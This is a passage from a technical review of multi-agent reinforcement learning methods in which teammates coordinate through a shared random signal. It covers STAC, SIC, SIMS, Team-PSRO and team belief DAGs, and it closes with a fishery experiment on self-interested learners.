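Koch's stability result has a closer counterpart in gradient learning. In the matching game, small departures from a settled pattern die out, whether or not the pattern uses the signal.

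## Teams trained with a fixed random signal

The proofs of convergence mostly rely on a table of responses or a record of past play, which ordinary policy networks lack. The evidence that networks can learn to use a signal without content therefore comes from training experiments. The first demonstrations with deep learning were two methods from 2019: Signal Instructed Coordination (SIC), presented by Chen and colleagues in September, and Soft Team Actor-Critic (STAC), presented by Celli and colleagues in December. Both give every member of a team the same random signal at the start of each episode and keep the signal's distribution fixed throughout training. They differ mainly in how they try to stop agents from ignoring the signal.

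### Weights that depend on the signal

STAC extends Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that adds an entropy bonus to the reward. Each team member has its own policy network because the members see different things and act at different points in the game. The whole team shares a single critic, which takes every member's private information as input during training.

Training repeats four steps:

1. A random source, which Celli and colleagues call the signaler, draws one of a fixed number of equally likely signals.
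2. The team plays a complete episode with that signal, and the program stores each step together with the signal.
3. The program picks a batch of 128 stored episodes, with equally many for each signal.
4. It uses the batch to update the critic and the policies.

Because the signal stays the same for the whole episode, it selects a joint plan as the random draw in a TMECor does, but nobody has to list the plans. The balanced batches let team members learn their responses to all signals at the same pace. When signals are equally likely, balancing only removes chance variation in how often each appears. It would matter more for rare signals, because one that occurred in 1% of games would appear about once in an ordinary batch of 128.

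A second network, called a *hypernetwork*, takes the signal and produces the weights of the policy network, which chooses the actions. The signal is not an additional input to the policy network itself. A member uses one set of weights on blue and another on white, which makes different responses easier to learn than if the same weights processed both colours. If each signal value has its own input to the hypernetwork, even a linear hypernetwork can give each value entirely separate weights, which is close to having a table.

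The critic's networks also depend on the signal. The value of one member going left depends on how the other member responds to the same signal, so a critic without the signal could only average over the other member's responses.

Celli and colleagues report that two design choices were important. First, team members share the hypernetworks that turn the signal into policy weights, which they call fundamental for giving signals a shared meaning. The small model of the matching game suggests why, since a lean towards one side grew faster with shared parameters and the members' leans could not cancel out. Second, the signal encodings in the critic's networks are fixed. When the program learned them along with everything else, performance got worse, and in some settings training did not converge. A plausible reason is that the policies and the critic's own representation of the signal were then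 both changing while the critic learned. The paper gives no scores for versions without these choices, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters.

### Two signals, three signals and poker

Celli and colleagues first tested teams on the matching game with K = 100, in which a team can guarantee 25 without a signal and 50 with one. They measured the team's worst-case payoff, which is its expected payoff against an opponent that plays the best response to the team's strategy.

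Methods without a signal did about as badly as the theory predicts. In Neural Fictitious Self-Play, each player learns a best response to the others' average past behaviour and also learns to imitate its own average. A team trained this way with shared rewards ended up close to 25. When members each imitate their own average behaviour, they lose the correlation between them. Teams trained with Soft Actor-Critic without signals never settled. Their members alternated between both going left and both going right, and the worst-case payoff is zero in either case.

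With two signals, STAC came close to 50. The entropy bonus did not prevent this, because with these payoffs and an opponent that picks each side equally often, its weight would have to exceed 25 to keep the members at 50–50 on every signal.

The unequal game is a harder test. Matching on the left pays 50 and matching on the right pays 100, and the team had three equally likely signals. If the members always agree, they can assign sides to the three signals in eight ways:

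| Signals on which both go left | Number of ways | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 33.3 |

The members learned to go left on two signals and right on the third, which is the TMECor. This is better evidence of learning than the two-signal result, because nothing about the signals indicates that the side with the smaller prize should get two of them. The team had to learn that from its losses to the opponent.

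The last test was three-player Leduc poker with a deck of six cards, in three ranks and two suits. Each player puts in one chip, and there are two betting rounds with a shared card revealed between them. Two of the players form the team and split their winnings equally. The signal still helped, but Celli and colleagues found that the members could usually reach some coordination just by responding to earlier bets. Similarly, if the second member in the matching game could see the first member's choice before making its own, the team could coordinate without a signal. The first member could choose by tossing a private coin and the second could copy that choice, which would guarantee the team K/2. In poker the opponent sees the bets too, which may be why a secret signal still helps.

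Celli and colleagues call their experiments preliminary, which seems right. In the matching games, each player chooses once between two actions, and a network with one hidden layer of 64 units is enough. Leduc poker is the only game they tested with more than one decision per player, and the signal made the least difference there.

### A bonus for using the signal

In SIC, the signal is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and each agent receives it as extra inputs to an otherwise ordinary policy network. Chen and colleagues deal with the risk that agents treat these numbers as noise by changing what the agents are rewarded for. During training, they add a bonus for the mutual information between the signal z and the joint action a in state s. There are two equivalent ways to write it, with H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

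I(z; a | s) = H(a | s) − H(a | s, z) = H(z) − H(z | s, a).

The first form shows that a team earns the bonus when its actions vary a lot overall but are predictable to someone who knows the signal. Teammates know the signal, so they can better anticipate one another, while an opponent who does not know it faces varied behaviour. The second form, which is easier to estimate, measures how much an observer of the state and the actions could learn about the signal.

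Calculating this exactly requires P(z | s, a), the probability of each signal given what the team did. That probability is unknown and changes as the agents learn. Chen and colleagues therefore train a separate network to guess the signal. Let U(z | s, a) be the probability that this network assigns to the signal that actually occurred. On average,

E[log P(z | s, a)] = E[log U(z | s, a)] + E[D(P ‖ U)],

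where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the guesses are from the true probabilities and is never negative. The left-hand side equals −H(z | s, a), so dropping D gives a lower bound:

I(z; a | s) ≥ H(z) + E[log U(z | s, a)].

This is called a variational bound. The signal's distribution is fixed, so H(z) is a constant, and the training program only has to raise the average of log U. It does this by both improving the guesses and changing the policies so that the actions reveal more about the signal. The full training objective is the critic's estimate of the reward plus α · E[log U], where α sets the weight of the bonus.

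At the junction, when A goes on blue and B goes on white, the mutual information is one bit. A fully trained guessing network also gives a bound of one bit. A half-trained network that assigns a probability of 0.8 to the correct colour gives a bound of only 0.68 bits, even though the cars already follow the lamp perfectly.

For a continuous signal, the guessing network outputs a list of numbers, and the program scores it by the squared difference from the true signal. This is equivalent to using a normal distribution centred on the guess, for which −log U is the squared error times a constant, plus another constant. A few discrete actions can never reveal a continuous signal completely. If the signal is one number and the team takes one joint action when it is positive and another when it is negative, the best guesses are about +0.8 and −0.8. The average squared error then falls from 1 to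 0.36, the lowest possible with two joint actions.

In their implementation, Chen and colleagues depart from this derivation by giving the guessing network the activations of each policy network's last hidden layer instead of the actions. They do this because, when policies are stochastic, it is hard to compute how a small change in the network weights affects a randomly sampled action. But the signal is an input to the policy networks, so the activations could contain it even if the final layer doesn't use it to select an action. The agents could then collect the full bonus while behaving identically on every signal. The mutual information between signal and activations is at least as large as that between signal and actions, so a high value for the first doesn't guarantee a high value for the second.

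### Rock, paper, scissors and well

The first SIC experiment is a game between two teams of two. Each agent chooses to access or to yield, and the two choices together determine the team's move. If both yield, the team plays rock. If exactly one accesses, the team plays paper or scissors, depending on which member accesses. If both access, the team plays well, which beats one of the other three moves and loses to two. (The published payoff table swaps paper and scissors, but this only changes the names.) A win earns 1 and a loss −1.

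The best strategy is to play rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each and never to play the well. Against this strategy, the well loses a third of a point on average. Members who randomise independently can avoid the well only if one of them always yields, which leaves the team with two moves. Their best compromise is for one member to access with probability 3/7 and the other with probability 1/3. The team then plays the well in one round out of seven, and an opponent that knows the members' policies can win 1/21 of a point per round, or about 0.05. A signal removes this small loss.

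Chen and colleagues trained both teams with SIC and REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, and gave each team its own signal of two random numbers. They drew 5,000 signals and recorded the team's response to each. Before training, each of the four moves came up about a quarter of the time, scattered over the whole range of signals. After training, the range was divided into three zones, one each for rock, paper and scissors, with about a third of the signals in each. Both teams' scores averaged zero.

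The bonus alone would not have produced three zones. Four equal zones have a mutual information of 2 bits and three have 1.58 bits, so playing well earns a slightly larger bonus. The bonus had a weight of 0.01 in this experiment, evidently too little to outweigh the points lost.

A second version has four rounds per episode. Each round uses one of four payoff tables, chosen at random, and each table has a different bad move. The agents see the table's number and the signal, which stays the same for all four rounds, and they learn their total reward only at the end. The SIC teams gradually stopped using the bad move in each table and played the other three about equally often. To do this, they had to divide the range of signals differently for each table. Reusing one signal for the whole episode did no harm because the opponents could not see the results of earlier rounds.

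Teams without a signal lost on average to SIC teams. When neither team had a signal, they drew on average, though on some tables they played only one move. Chen and colleagues do not report results for a team with a signal but no bonus in this game. Predictable teams do worse in this game, so the agents might have learned to use the signal even without the bonus.

### Predators and prey

The only test of the bonus on its own comes from a chase game. Slow predators try to touch faster prey on a flat map with two large obstacles. All predators earn a reward whenever one of them touches a prey, and all prey lose by it. Chen and colleagues added SIC to two standard methods of centralised training, MADDPG and COMA, and ran ten training runs of each. They then matched predators from each method with prey from each method. These are the scores of predators trained with MADDPG, where higher is better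 for the predators:

| Prey | No signal | Signal, no bonus | Signal and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Two against two** | | | |
| COMA | 132.3 ± 9.9 | 133.6 ± 7.2 | 139.3 ± 7.5 |
| MADDPG | 3.07 ± 0.65 | 3.14 ± 0.56 | 3.32 ± 0.47 |
| COMA with SIC | 139.4 ± 13.4 | 140.8 ± 15.1 | 145.1 ± 11.6 |
| MADDPG with SIC | 2.81 ± 0.44 | 3.13 ± 0.44 | 3.15 ± 0.25 |
| **Four against four** | | | |
| COMA | 76.3 ± 12.7 | 75.9 ± 10.2 | 78.6 ± 13.1 |
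| MADDPG | 41.3 ± 3.9 | 39.6 ± 6.6 | 42.2 ± 4.7 |
| COMA with SIC | 57.3 ± 8.8 | 56.5 ± 9.2 | 58.2 ± 8.4 |
| MADDPG with SIC | 37.3 ± 3.7 | 38.8 ± 6.0 | 41.5 ± 5.2 |

The predators with the bonus score highest in every row, but their lead over predators with a signal and no bonus is always smaller than the spread of either score. If the spreads are standard deviations over ten runs, none of these eight differences reaches two standard errors. The rows also aren't independent, since the same predators presumably faced all four kinds of prey. A signal without the bonus made almost no difference, and in the larger game it lowered the score in three of the four rows. The results fit the concern that agents ignore a signal unless something makes them use it, but are too noisy to establish it.

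Chen and colleagues' claim that SIC significantly outperforms the other models and brings stable improvements is stronger than these results support. In the two-against-two game, COMA predators did worse with SIC than without it against two of the four kinds of prey. The MADDPG agents in that game also used twice the learning rate of those with SIC, which could account for part of any difference. The clearest gain is for prey in the four-against-four game, where MADDPG predators scored 76.3 against prey trained with COMA and 57.3 when those prey had SIC. In the two-against-two game, though, adding SIC to COMA prey made them slightly easier to catch.

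Chen and colleagues also replayed one starting position 10,000 times. There were 3,068 collisions when MADDPG controlled both sides, 3,806 when the predators had SIC, and 2,041 when the prey had it. Collisions happened in more varied places, and one predator sometimes drove prey into the gap between the obstacles, where the other was waiting. These differences are much larger than those in the table, but they come from a single starting position, so they are weak evidence about the game as a whole.

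Even if SIC works as intended, its effect here is likely to be small, for two reasons. Predators can see each other's positions and speeds, so they can coordinate using what they see, as the poker players did. The opponents in these matches had also finished learning, so being unpredictable helped little. Unlike STAC's worst-case payoff, the predator-prey scores mostly do not measure what a team gains from being unpredictable.

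### Comparing the two remedies

SIC rewards agents for using the signal, whereas STAC only makes the signal easy to use. STAC's hypernetwork could still produce the same weights for every signal, and the reward would not penalise this unless the game itself did. STAC therefore depends on the game to make varied behaviour worthwhile, as an adaptive opponent does.

SIC's bonus applies whether or not the game rewards variety. That should help early in training, when the benefit of responding to the signal is too small to detect among random rewards. But it can also lead agents to vary their actions when one joint action is best, so the designer has to choose a weight for the bonus that avoids this. Chen and colleagues used 0.0001 for the two-against-two version of a game and 0.01 for the four-against-four version of the same game.

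Sharing parameters suits games in which teammates should match. SIC's agents share none, and in its first game they need to respond differently to the same signal, because paper and scissors each require one member to access while the other yields. STAC could handle such games too, since each member also has its own inputs, but the only simple games Celli and colleagues tested required matching. Neither paper tests the other's method, and the two have no game in common, so the 2019 results can't show which remedy works better. The methods are also compatible, and in October 2019 Mahajan, Rashid and colleagues used both a hypernetwork and an information bonus in *MAVEN*.

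In both methods, the agents in a team receive the same reward and learn together, with a critic or a guessing network that receives every agent's information. The team learns a private code. If two SIC agents came from different training runs of the rock-paper-scissors-well game, their zones would lie in unrelated places. Each would still access a third of the time, but both would do so in about one round out of nine. An opponent that exploited this could win 1/9 of a point per round, more than the 1/21 the team would lose with the best policies that ignore the signal. Agents with separate rewards may also have no incentive to follow the code, and Danassis and colleagues later studied a signal in that setting. Cacciamani and colleagues kept the common reward but let the team learn how often each signal should occur.

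### Shared randomness in later methods

Several later methods instead give agents a common random input to help them explore together during training. In MAVEN, the team draws a hidden variable at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end, so that the members try out one joint behaviour consistently instead of each experimenting separately. The draw can depend on the starting state, so it isn't strictly exogenous. Like Chen and colleagues, Mahajan and colleagues saw that all values of the variable could produce the same behaviour, and added a mutual-information bonus to prevent this. The network that guesses the variable takes as input the agents' action probabilities over the whole episode, which ties the bonus to behaviour more closely than hidden activations do. They also point out that the variational bound is easier to make exact when the variable has a limited number of values.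 In a ten-step game in which the team has to commit to an unpromising first move, MAVEN learned the best policy, worth 13, while the method it builds on got stuck at 10.

In *A Variational Approach to Mutual Information-Based Coordination for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) give the agents a new common random input at every step and reward mutual information between their actions. Without the common input, this mutual information would always be zero. Early in training, four predators that started in the middle of the map tended to spread out in pairs, which is useful when it takes two to catch a prey. Predators that explored independently did not do this.

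Then Kim and colleagues took the randomness away. They replaced the common input with its average value, a constant, once training was over:

| Predators | Random input | Constant input |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 413 | 409 |
| 3 | 734 | 743 |
| 4 | 1,123 | 1,147 |

Once trained, the teams did just as well without the random signal, which had helped them find good joint behaviour. If agents do need the random values during play, Kim and colleagues suggest giving them all the same random number generator and seed in advance. The agents then don't need to communicate, but their clocks must be synchronised.

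A constant input should be good enough whenever the team has no adaptive opponent, even if its members have different information. *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gardiner, Romero and colleagues, 2026) studies one-round cooperative games in which each player gets a separate question and nobody can communicate. No shared random signal can improve on the best deterministic strategy in these games. Gardiner and colleagues trained agents that could beat this limit in some of the games by measuring entangled quantum particles, which allow correlations that no shared signal can produce. The agents sometimes failed to use the entanglement, much as other agents ignore a shared signal. In one game, three training runs got stuck at the best result possible without entanglement, but every run with an entropy bonus got past it.

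Another way to keep agents from ignoring random numbers is to build the response into the network, as Patil and colleagues did with agents that rank themselves by their random numbers. When they replaced the ranking with dropout, which adds noise by switching off random parts of a network, the agents did no better than random play in the two-agent game. In a food-gathering task, removing the ranking made little difference, because the agents' different positions already gave them different roles. The method also has trouble with larger teams when rewards are rare. When five agents had to pick five different actions, random play succeeded only 3.8% of the time, and training failed even with additional rewards to guide it.

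The newest approach assigns meanings to the signal before the agents learn, so they don't have to agree on them. In *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation*, agents learn from recorded behaviour instead of by trial and error. An algorithm first groups the recorded joint actions into a limited number of patterns. It then divides the range of a random input into regions, one for each pattern, sized to match how often the pattern occurs in the data. These regions resemble SIC's three zones, except that the algorithm sets the boundaries. A central "teacher" network learns to produce the right pattern for each region, and separate "student" networks learn to imitate parts of its output.

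In a test where two agents must choose opposite actions, the teacher produced only the two correct combinations. Students that drew their random inputs separately produced all four possible combinations. When the students shared a random signal that selected the pattern, with nothing else changed, they concentrated on the correct two.

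## Learning how often each signal should occur

In both STAC and SIC, the designer fixes the signal's distribution before training. This limits a team when the number of signals doesn't suit the game. With prizes of 50 and 100 in the matching game, a team with five equally likely signals can guarantee at most 30.7, while a team that can choose the frequencies needs only two signals to guarantee 33.3. Cacciamani and colleagues let the team learn the frequencies along with the responses. In their method, Signal Mediated Strategies (SIMS), the team first finds good joint behaviour without a signal, then learns to reproduce it with one.

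### Practice with extra information

In the first phase, the team plays a relaxed version of the game in which the members share everything they have seen and done. In the matching game, the second mover sees which side the first mover has picked. The first mover can randomise privately and the second can copy the choice, so they never pick different sides.

Members who share all their information act like a single player, so the relaxed game is a contest between two players. Neural Fictitious Self-Play (NFSP) did badly when Celli and colleagues used it on the original three-player game, but theory supports its use in two-player contests, where the players' average behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium if they learn good enough replies to each other. Cacciamani and colleagues therefore run NFSP on the relaxed game and store the joint actions it produces.

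Before storing a record, the program deletes whatever the members would not know in the real game. When the second mover copies a move to the left, the record keeps the joint action "left, left" but not that one member saw the other's move. If practice has gone well in the unequal game, two thirds of the records are "left, left" (the side with a reward of 50) and the rest are "right, right".

### Imitation with a signal

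In the second phase, each member j has a network that takes an observation o and a signal k and gives probabilities for its actions. The team's joint behaviour is the mixture

P(a | o) = Σ μ_k · Π π_j(a_j | o, k), summed over the signals k,

where the product runs over the members and μ_k is the probability of signal k. This is the formula for the two cars and the lamp, except that training now adjusts μ_k as well. For a recorded joint action t, the loss is

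L = −log P(t | o) + β Σ μ_k Σ H(π_j(· | o, k)),

where H is the entropy of one member's action and the inner sum runs over the members. Rewards play no part in this phase. The first term is small when the mixture gives the recorded joint actions a high probability.

Ignoring the signal makes this term larger. In the unequal game, the best that members who ignore it can do is each go left independently two thirds of the time, which gives an average of 1.84 bits per record. Using the signal can reduce this to 0.92 bits. The difference is the mutual information between the two members' recorded actions. Unlike SIC's bonus, the loss therefore encourages members to use the signal only to the extent that those actions depended on each other.

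Imitation also avoids a problem from the small model of the matching game, where agents often settled on the same side for both colours. Suppose half the records are "left, left" and half are "right, right", and blue and white are equally likely. Each member chooses left with probability 1/2 + c + d on blue and 1/2 + c − d on white, so c is their shared preference for left regardless of colour, and d is their response to the colour. When c and d are small, they change the average of log P (in natural logarithms) by about 4d² − 4c². In the matching game, they raise the reward by 2d² + 2c². Learning from rewards therefore strengthens both the shared preference and the response to colour, while imitation strengthens only the response to colour and shrinks the shared preference.

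The entropy term is zero when every member has one definite action for each signal, so it pushes the team towards a single joint action per signal. Cacciamani and colleagues keep its weight β at 0 for the first half of training and then raise it steadily to 1. They report that this makes training more stable. This may be because, in the same approximation, the term lowers the loss by about 4β(c² + d²), so at β = 1 it cancels the pressure against a common lean. If β were 1 from the start, the members could all settle on the same side for every signal before they had learned to respond differently to different signals. Cacciamani and colleagues also update the signal's probabilities only once every 20 training steps, which again helps stability.

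The loss works less well in longer games because it scores each step separately, although the signal stays the same for the whole episode. Suppose a team has to match its opponent in two rounds, and the records contain all four sequences of sides equally often. A team that goes left in both rounds on one signal and right in both on the other fits these records perfectly, since half of its moves in each round go left. But an opponent that has seen the first round can predict the second. Scoring whole episodes, with the product over all steps inside the sum over signals, would fix this.

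### When practice gives the exact answer

Cacciamani and colleagues prove that practice in the relaxed game can lead to the team's best strategy if teammates have *symmetric observations*, meaning that the team, treated as one player, forgets nothing except its own actions. Under this condition, every Nash equilibrium of the relaxed game corresponds to a TMECor of the real game, and vice versa. The matching game and Goofspiel meet the condition, but poker does not, because each player holds private cards.

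The proof uses the fact that team members who draw a joint plan before play do not need to watch each other. Each knows the whole plan and has seen the same outside events, so each can work out what the other has done. Seeing a teammate's actions therefore allows no joint behaviour that a shared draw could not already produce.

The relaxed game is also much easier to solve. A player who forgets nothing can randomise separately at each decision and still produce any distribution of outcomes that choosing a complete plan at random could. A linear program therefore needs one variable for each sequence of the player's own moves instead of one for each plan. With ten situations and two actions in each, a player can have 1,024 plans but only 21 sequences, counting the empty one. Converting the solution back into a distribution over joint plans also takes polynomial time.

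This is consistent with Celli and Gatti's finding that the general problem is NP-hard, because the hard cases involve teammates who know different things. The theorem also depends on the shared draw. Without it, the problem is NP-hard even when teammates have no private information.

When teammates hold private cards, they can learn bad habits from practice. Suppose a member may guess the colour of a teammate's card, which is red or black with equal probability. The team wins 1 for a correct guess, loses 10 for a wrong one and gets nothing if the member passes. In the relaxed game, the member sees the card and always guesses correctly. Once the card is deleted from the records, the member appears to guess red or black at random, equally often, and never pass. A team that imitates this play loses 4.5 per round on average, and no shared signal can help.

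Cacciamani and colleagues still recommend relaxed practice for such games because, they argue, it produces meaningful records. A designer could run the method on poker, but without any guarantee, although *Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* (2024) describes it as inapplicable to that game. The published experiments do not show whether the method would work there, because the teammates in them have no private information beyond their own moves.

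### Matching games and a patrol

The main experiments use the unequal matching game with prizes of 100 and 50, in one version where each team member moves once and another where each moves twice. The team had five signals, although two are enough. Cacciamani and colleagues averaged the results over ten training runs. In both versions, SIMS came close to the optimal reward, and the amount an opponent could gain by exploiting the team fell towards zero. In the shorter game, any division of the five signals works if the signals for the less valuable side have a total probability of two thirds.

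Three other methods fell well short, and two of them, NFSP and QMIX, learned from the original game without a signal. QMIX estimates the value of each agent's actions and combines the estimates so that when each agent picks its own best action, together they pick the best joint action. No team without a signal can guarantee more than 17.2 in the shorter game, so the failure of these two methods is little evidence about how signals acquire meaning.

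The failure of SIC-MADDPG, the version of SIC built on MADDPG, is more informative, because its agents have a signal and earn a bonus for using it. Cacciamani and colleagues suspect that rewards in these games are too rare for methods that adjust policies directly. But rare rewards can hardly be the whole explanation in the shorter game, where a team playing at random wins a prize in a quarter of all rounds. The failure also doesn't show that agents cannot learn a signal's meaning from rewards, because agents trained with STAC learned it in the same short game with three equally likely signals. Cacciamani and colleagues did not include STAC in their comparison.

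They also did not test SIMS with fixed, equal frequencies, so it is unclear how much learning the frequencies contributed. In the shorter game, equal frequencies would have reduced the team's payoff only slightly. The practice phase clearly matters, though. When QMIX supplied the records from the relaxed game instead of NFSP, the results were unstable and the team was easier to exploit. QMIX looks for a single best joint action and is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium against an opponent that adapts. The networks learn by imitating the records, so they reproduce any poor play in them.

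In the patrolling game, two defenders start at the centre of a small grid with four sites to protect. After three moves, an opponent who cannot see them attacks one site. The team earns 1 if both defenders are there and loses 1 otherwise. The best strategy is to send both defenders to the same site, chosen at random, which earns −0.5 on average, compared with −0.875 if each defender chooses a site independently.

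The team had four signals. Maps of where each defender spent its time show that both went to the same site on any given signal. The team also reached the optimal reward, which required a different site for each signal. If the pair had picked a site at random for each signal, they would have covered all four sites in only 24 of 256 cases.

Cacciamani and colleagues write that two signals are enough in all their games, but two cannot be enough in this one, because the defenders could not give all four sites the best possible protection. Equal frequencies are optimal in this game, so it tests whether the defenders share a code more than whether they can find unusual frequencies.

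### Behaviour first, labels afterwards

Agents in STAC and SIC discover good joint behaviour by acting on the signal. In SIMS, the team first discovers what to do without a signal, and its members coordinate by watching each other. The signal later acquires meaning through imitation, as a label for joint actions already in the records.

The labels are still arbitrary, and a second training run could attach them differently. The members of one team agree on them only because the loss compares their joint behaviour with recorded joint actions. If each member instead imitated only its own half of the "left, left" and "right, right" records, it could fit them perfectly by going left on blue and right on white, by doing the reverse, or by ignoring the colour and tossing a coin. Nothing in training would make the two members' responses match. SIMS shows how a designer can give a signal meaning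 when the training program has access to the whole team's actions, but it does not show that separate learners would arrive at a shared meaning.

*Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (October 2026) follows the same order, joint behaviour first and labels second, but takes the frequencies directly from the data. These frequencies can differ between observations, whereas SIMS has a single distribution for the whole game. The method had the highest average score in one set of simulated StarCraft battles, 16.7 compared with 15.6 for the best earlier methods. In a newer set it scored 11.9, compared with 14.0 for the best earlier method. The agents in these benchmarks drew their random inputs separately by default, so the main evidence for the shared signal remains the small test in which two agents must choose opposite actions.

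### Adding one joint policy at a time

Another way to find the right frequencies is *column generation*, which starts from a short list of joint plans. A program computes the best frequencies for the plans on the list, adds a plan that does better against the opponent's resulting strategy, and repeats until no such plan exists. In the unequal matching game, suppose the list starts with only "left, left". The opponent responds by always going right, so the program adds "right, right". It then finds the frequencies two thirds and one third, and stops.

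In *Team-PSRO for Learning Approximate TMECor in Large Team Games*, McAleer, Farina and colleagues (2023) extend this approach to games that are too large to write out. They train each new joint policy by cooperative reinforcement learning and estimate its payoffs from sample matches. During play, a shared draw selects one of the stored joint policies. Each signal stands for a complete set of trained networks, so no network has to learn how to respond to it.

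In a simulated football game, teams trained this way beat teams trained by ordinary self-play, the only baseline. A variant that also pairs members from different stored policies did better still. With ten stored policies, a team of two has 100 possible pairings. Mixing policies helps only if they are compatible. In the matching game, the extra pairings are "left, right" and "right, left", which earn no reward.

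The method converges to an approximate TMECor if reinforcement learning finds nearly optimal replies, but the list may have to grow very long first. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (2024) describes direct use of the method as infeasible for large team games. A variant in *Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (2024) makes each reply easier to learn by updating the teammates one after another.

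### Exact solutions with a team belief DAG

The most developed exact method is the team belief DAG, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022. A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is a network of one-way links without loops. The method also works when teammates hold different private information. In a poker game, it works as if the team had a coordinator who sees the bets but none of the cards. Before a team member acts, the coordinator prescribes one action for each card the member might hold. The member takes the action prescribed for its actual card, and the coordinator then rules out every card for which it prescribed a different action. The coordinator's belief is the set of deals that remain possible.

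This coordinator never forgets, so methods for two-player games apply. Different sequences of play often lead to the same belief, and merging them saves a lot of space. In one game of Liar's Dice between two teams of three, Carminati and colleagues report about 5.9 billion positions before merging and fewer than 500,000 nodes in the two teams' graphs afterwards. To play the solution, the team members use one shared draw to settle all the coordinator's random choices in advance. Each member then works out the prescriptions alone.

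Carminati and colleagues compared this method with column generation in games where two players face one opponent. These are the times to reach an accuracy of 0.0001, including preparation. The number k measures how much the teammates' information differs:

| Game | Positions | k | Team belief DAG | Column generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker, 8 cards | 8,401 | 16 | 1 min 38 s | 0.3 s |
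| Kuhn poker, 12 cards | 33,001 | 24 | out of memory | 1.4 s |
| Leduc poker, 5 ranks | 98,606 | 10 | 21 s | 28 min |
| Liar's Dice, 4-sided dice | 524,225 | 8 | 2 min 31 s | 3 h 19 min |
| Leduc poker, up to 5 bets per round | 1,299,005 | 4 | 43 s | over 6 h |

How much the teammates' information differs affects the DAG more than the size of the game does. Kuhn poker with 12 cards is a small game, but the coordinator has to prescribe an action for every card. Column generation avoids this computation because it considers only a few joint plans at a time. Under symmetric observations, the DAG method also runs in polynomial time, so it covers the case in Cacciamani and colleagues' theorem.

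*Enhanced Equilibria-Solving via Private Information Pre-Branch Structure in Adversarial Team Games* proposes a smaller conversion that considers the teammates' possible cards one at a time instead of prescribing an action for all of them together. With two members, two actions and 12 cards, the stated growth for one round of team moves falls from 2²⁴, or about 17 million, to 22², or 484. In small poker games, the method ran 183 to 694 times faster than a conversion from 2022. The paper claims that its conversion preserves the team's best strategies, but this probably holds only under narrower conditions than the paper gives. If the claim held for every team game, short games with two teammates could be solved in polynomial time. That problem is NP-hard, so P would equal NP.

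## Self-interested agents that learn separately

In the team experiments, the agents shared a reward, and the training program could use every member's information. Danassis and colleagues removed both conditions. In their simulated fishery, each agent earns money only from its own catch and trains its own network on its own experience. All the agents see the same signal, and they get no bonus for using it.

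### The fishery

At each step, every agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1. Let E be the total effort, s the current stock of fish, and S the level at which the stock settles if nobody fishes. The total catch is

H = E · s/(2S), or the whole stock s if that is smaller.

The remaining fish, w = s − H, then reproduce:

next s = w · exp(r · (1 − w/S)),

where r is the growth rate, set to 1 in the main experiments. The agents divide the catch in proportion to their efforts and sell it at a price of 1, and fishing costs nothing. Each agent keeps everything it catches, but a smaller stock makes fishing harder for all of them afterwards. Economists call this the tragedy of the commons.

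If N agents always fish at full effort, they remove a fraction N/(2S) of the stock at each step. When fish are scarce, the remainder multiplies by almost e^r, so the stock survives only if more than 1/e^r of it is left after each harvest. This gives the *limit of sustainable harvesting*, S = N · e^r/(2(e^r − 1)), which is about 0.79N when r = 1. At or below S = N/2, the *limit of immediate depletion*, full effort removes every fish in one step.

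For four agents, these limits are 3.16 and 2. Every episode starts with the stock at S, so full effort catches 2 units of fish in the first step, if there are that many:

- If S is 3.5, 1.5 units remain and the stock survives indefinitely.
- If S is 2.5, 0.5 units remain and grow back to 1.1, but the stock dwindles to nothing over the following steps.
- If S is 1.8, no fish remain after the first step.

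Danassis and colleagues measure abundance with a multiplier, M, which is S divided by the limit of sustainable harvesting. Immediate depletion begins at an M of about 0.63. They tested values of M from 0.2 (extreme scarcity) to 1.2.

### What each agent sees

Each agent receives its own effort and revenue from the previous step as inputs, plus the signal. The signal cycles through G arbitrary values in a fixed order, starting from a random point in each episode. Each value has its own input, which is 1 when that value comes up and 0 otherwise. In most runs, G equals the number of agents. The no-signal control uses G = 1, so the signal never changes.

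The agents cannot see the stock, the number of other agents or what the others do. However, an agent that fished in the previous step, unlike one that rested, has enough information to infer how large the stock was, because its revenue divided by its effort is s/(2S).

Danassis and colleagues gave each agent a network with two layers of 64 units and trained it with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. They tested populations of 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 agents and repeated every setting eight times. An episode ends after 500 steps or when the fish run out. Training lasts up to 5,000 episodes but stops early if episodes stay long and total rewards stay steady for 200 consecutive episodes.

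Every signal value adds 64 weights to the network's first layer, so an agent with 32 values has almost 2,000 more weights than an agent in the control. Danassis and colleagues' statement that adding the signal leaves the network's capacity unchanged is therefore not strictly true.

### How large the gains were

With the signal, the agents' total earnings rose by 258% on average and by up to 3,306%. The average covers 44 equally weighted settings, which combine four populations of 8 to 64 agents with eleven levels of abundance. The median gain was only about 19%. Four settings with gains above 1,000% account for three quarters of the average, and the other 40 average 69%. Earnings rose with a p-value below 0.05 in 30 of the 44 settings and fell in two.

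The largest percentage gains come from settings in which agents without the signal depleted the fishery almost at once. The 3,306% gain is for eight agents at M = 0.4, where earnings rose from 4.7 to 160. The fish lasted about 11 steps on average without the signal and 491 with it. Per step, the agents caught more without the signal, 0.42 compared with 0.33. The signal had a real benefit because it kept the fishery alive, but the percentage is so large mostly because the fish ran out so quickly without it.

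The signal also widened the range of settings in which the fish survived, by 46% on average. This matches the increase from 13 to 19 in the number of settings with M up to 1 where episodes averaged at least 475 steps. Half of that increase comes from groups of 32 agents, where the fish survived at four levels of abundance with the signal and at one without it.

Danassis and colleagues report that training with the signal converged 13% faster on average when fish were scarce (M up to 1), although the values in their appendix average 16%. In 15 of these 36 settings, training did not converge within 5,000 episodes with or without the signal, and these count as no change. When fish were abundant, training was 14% slower with the signal.

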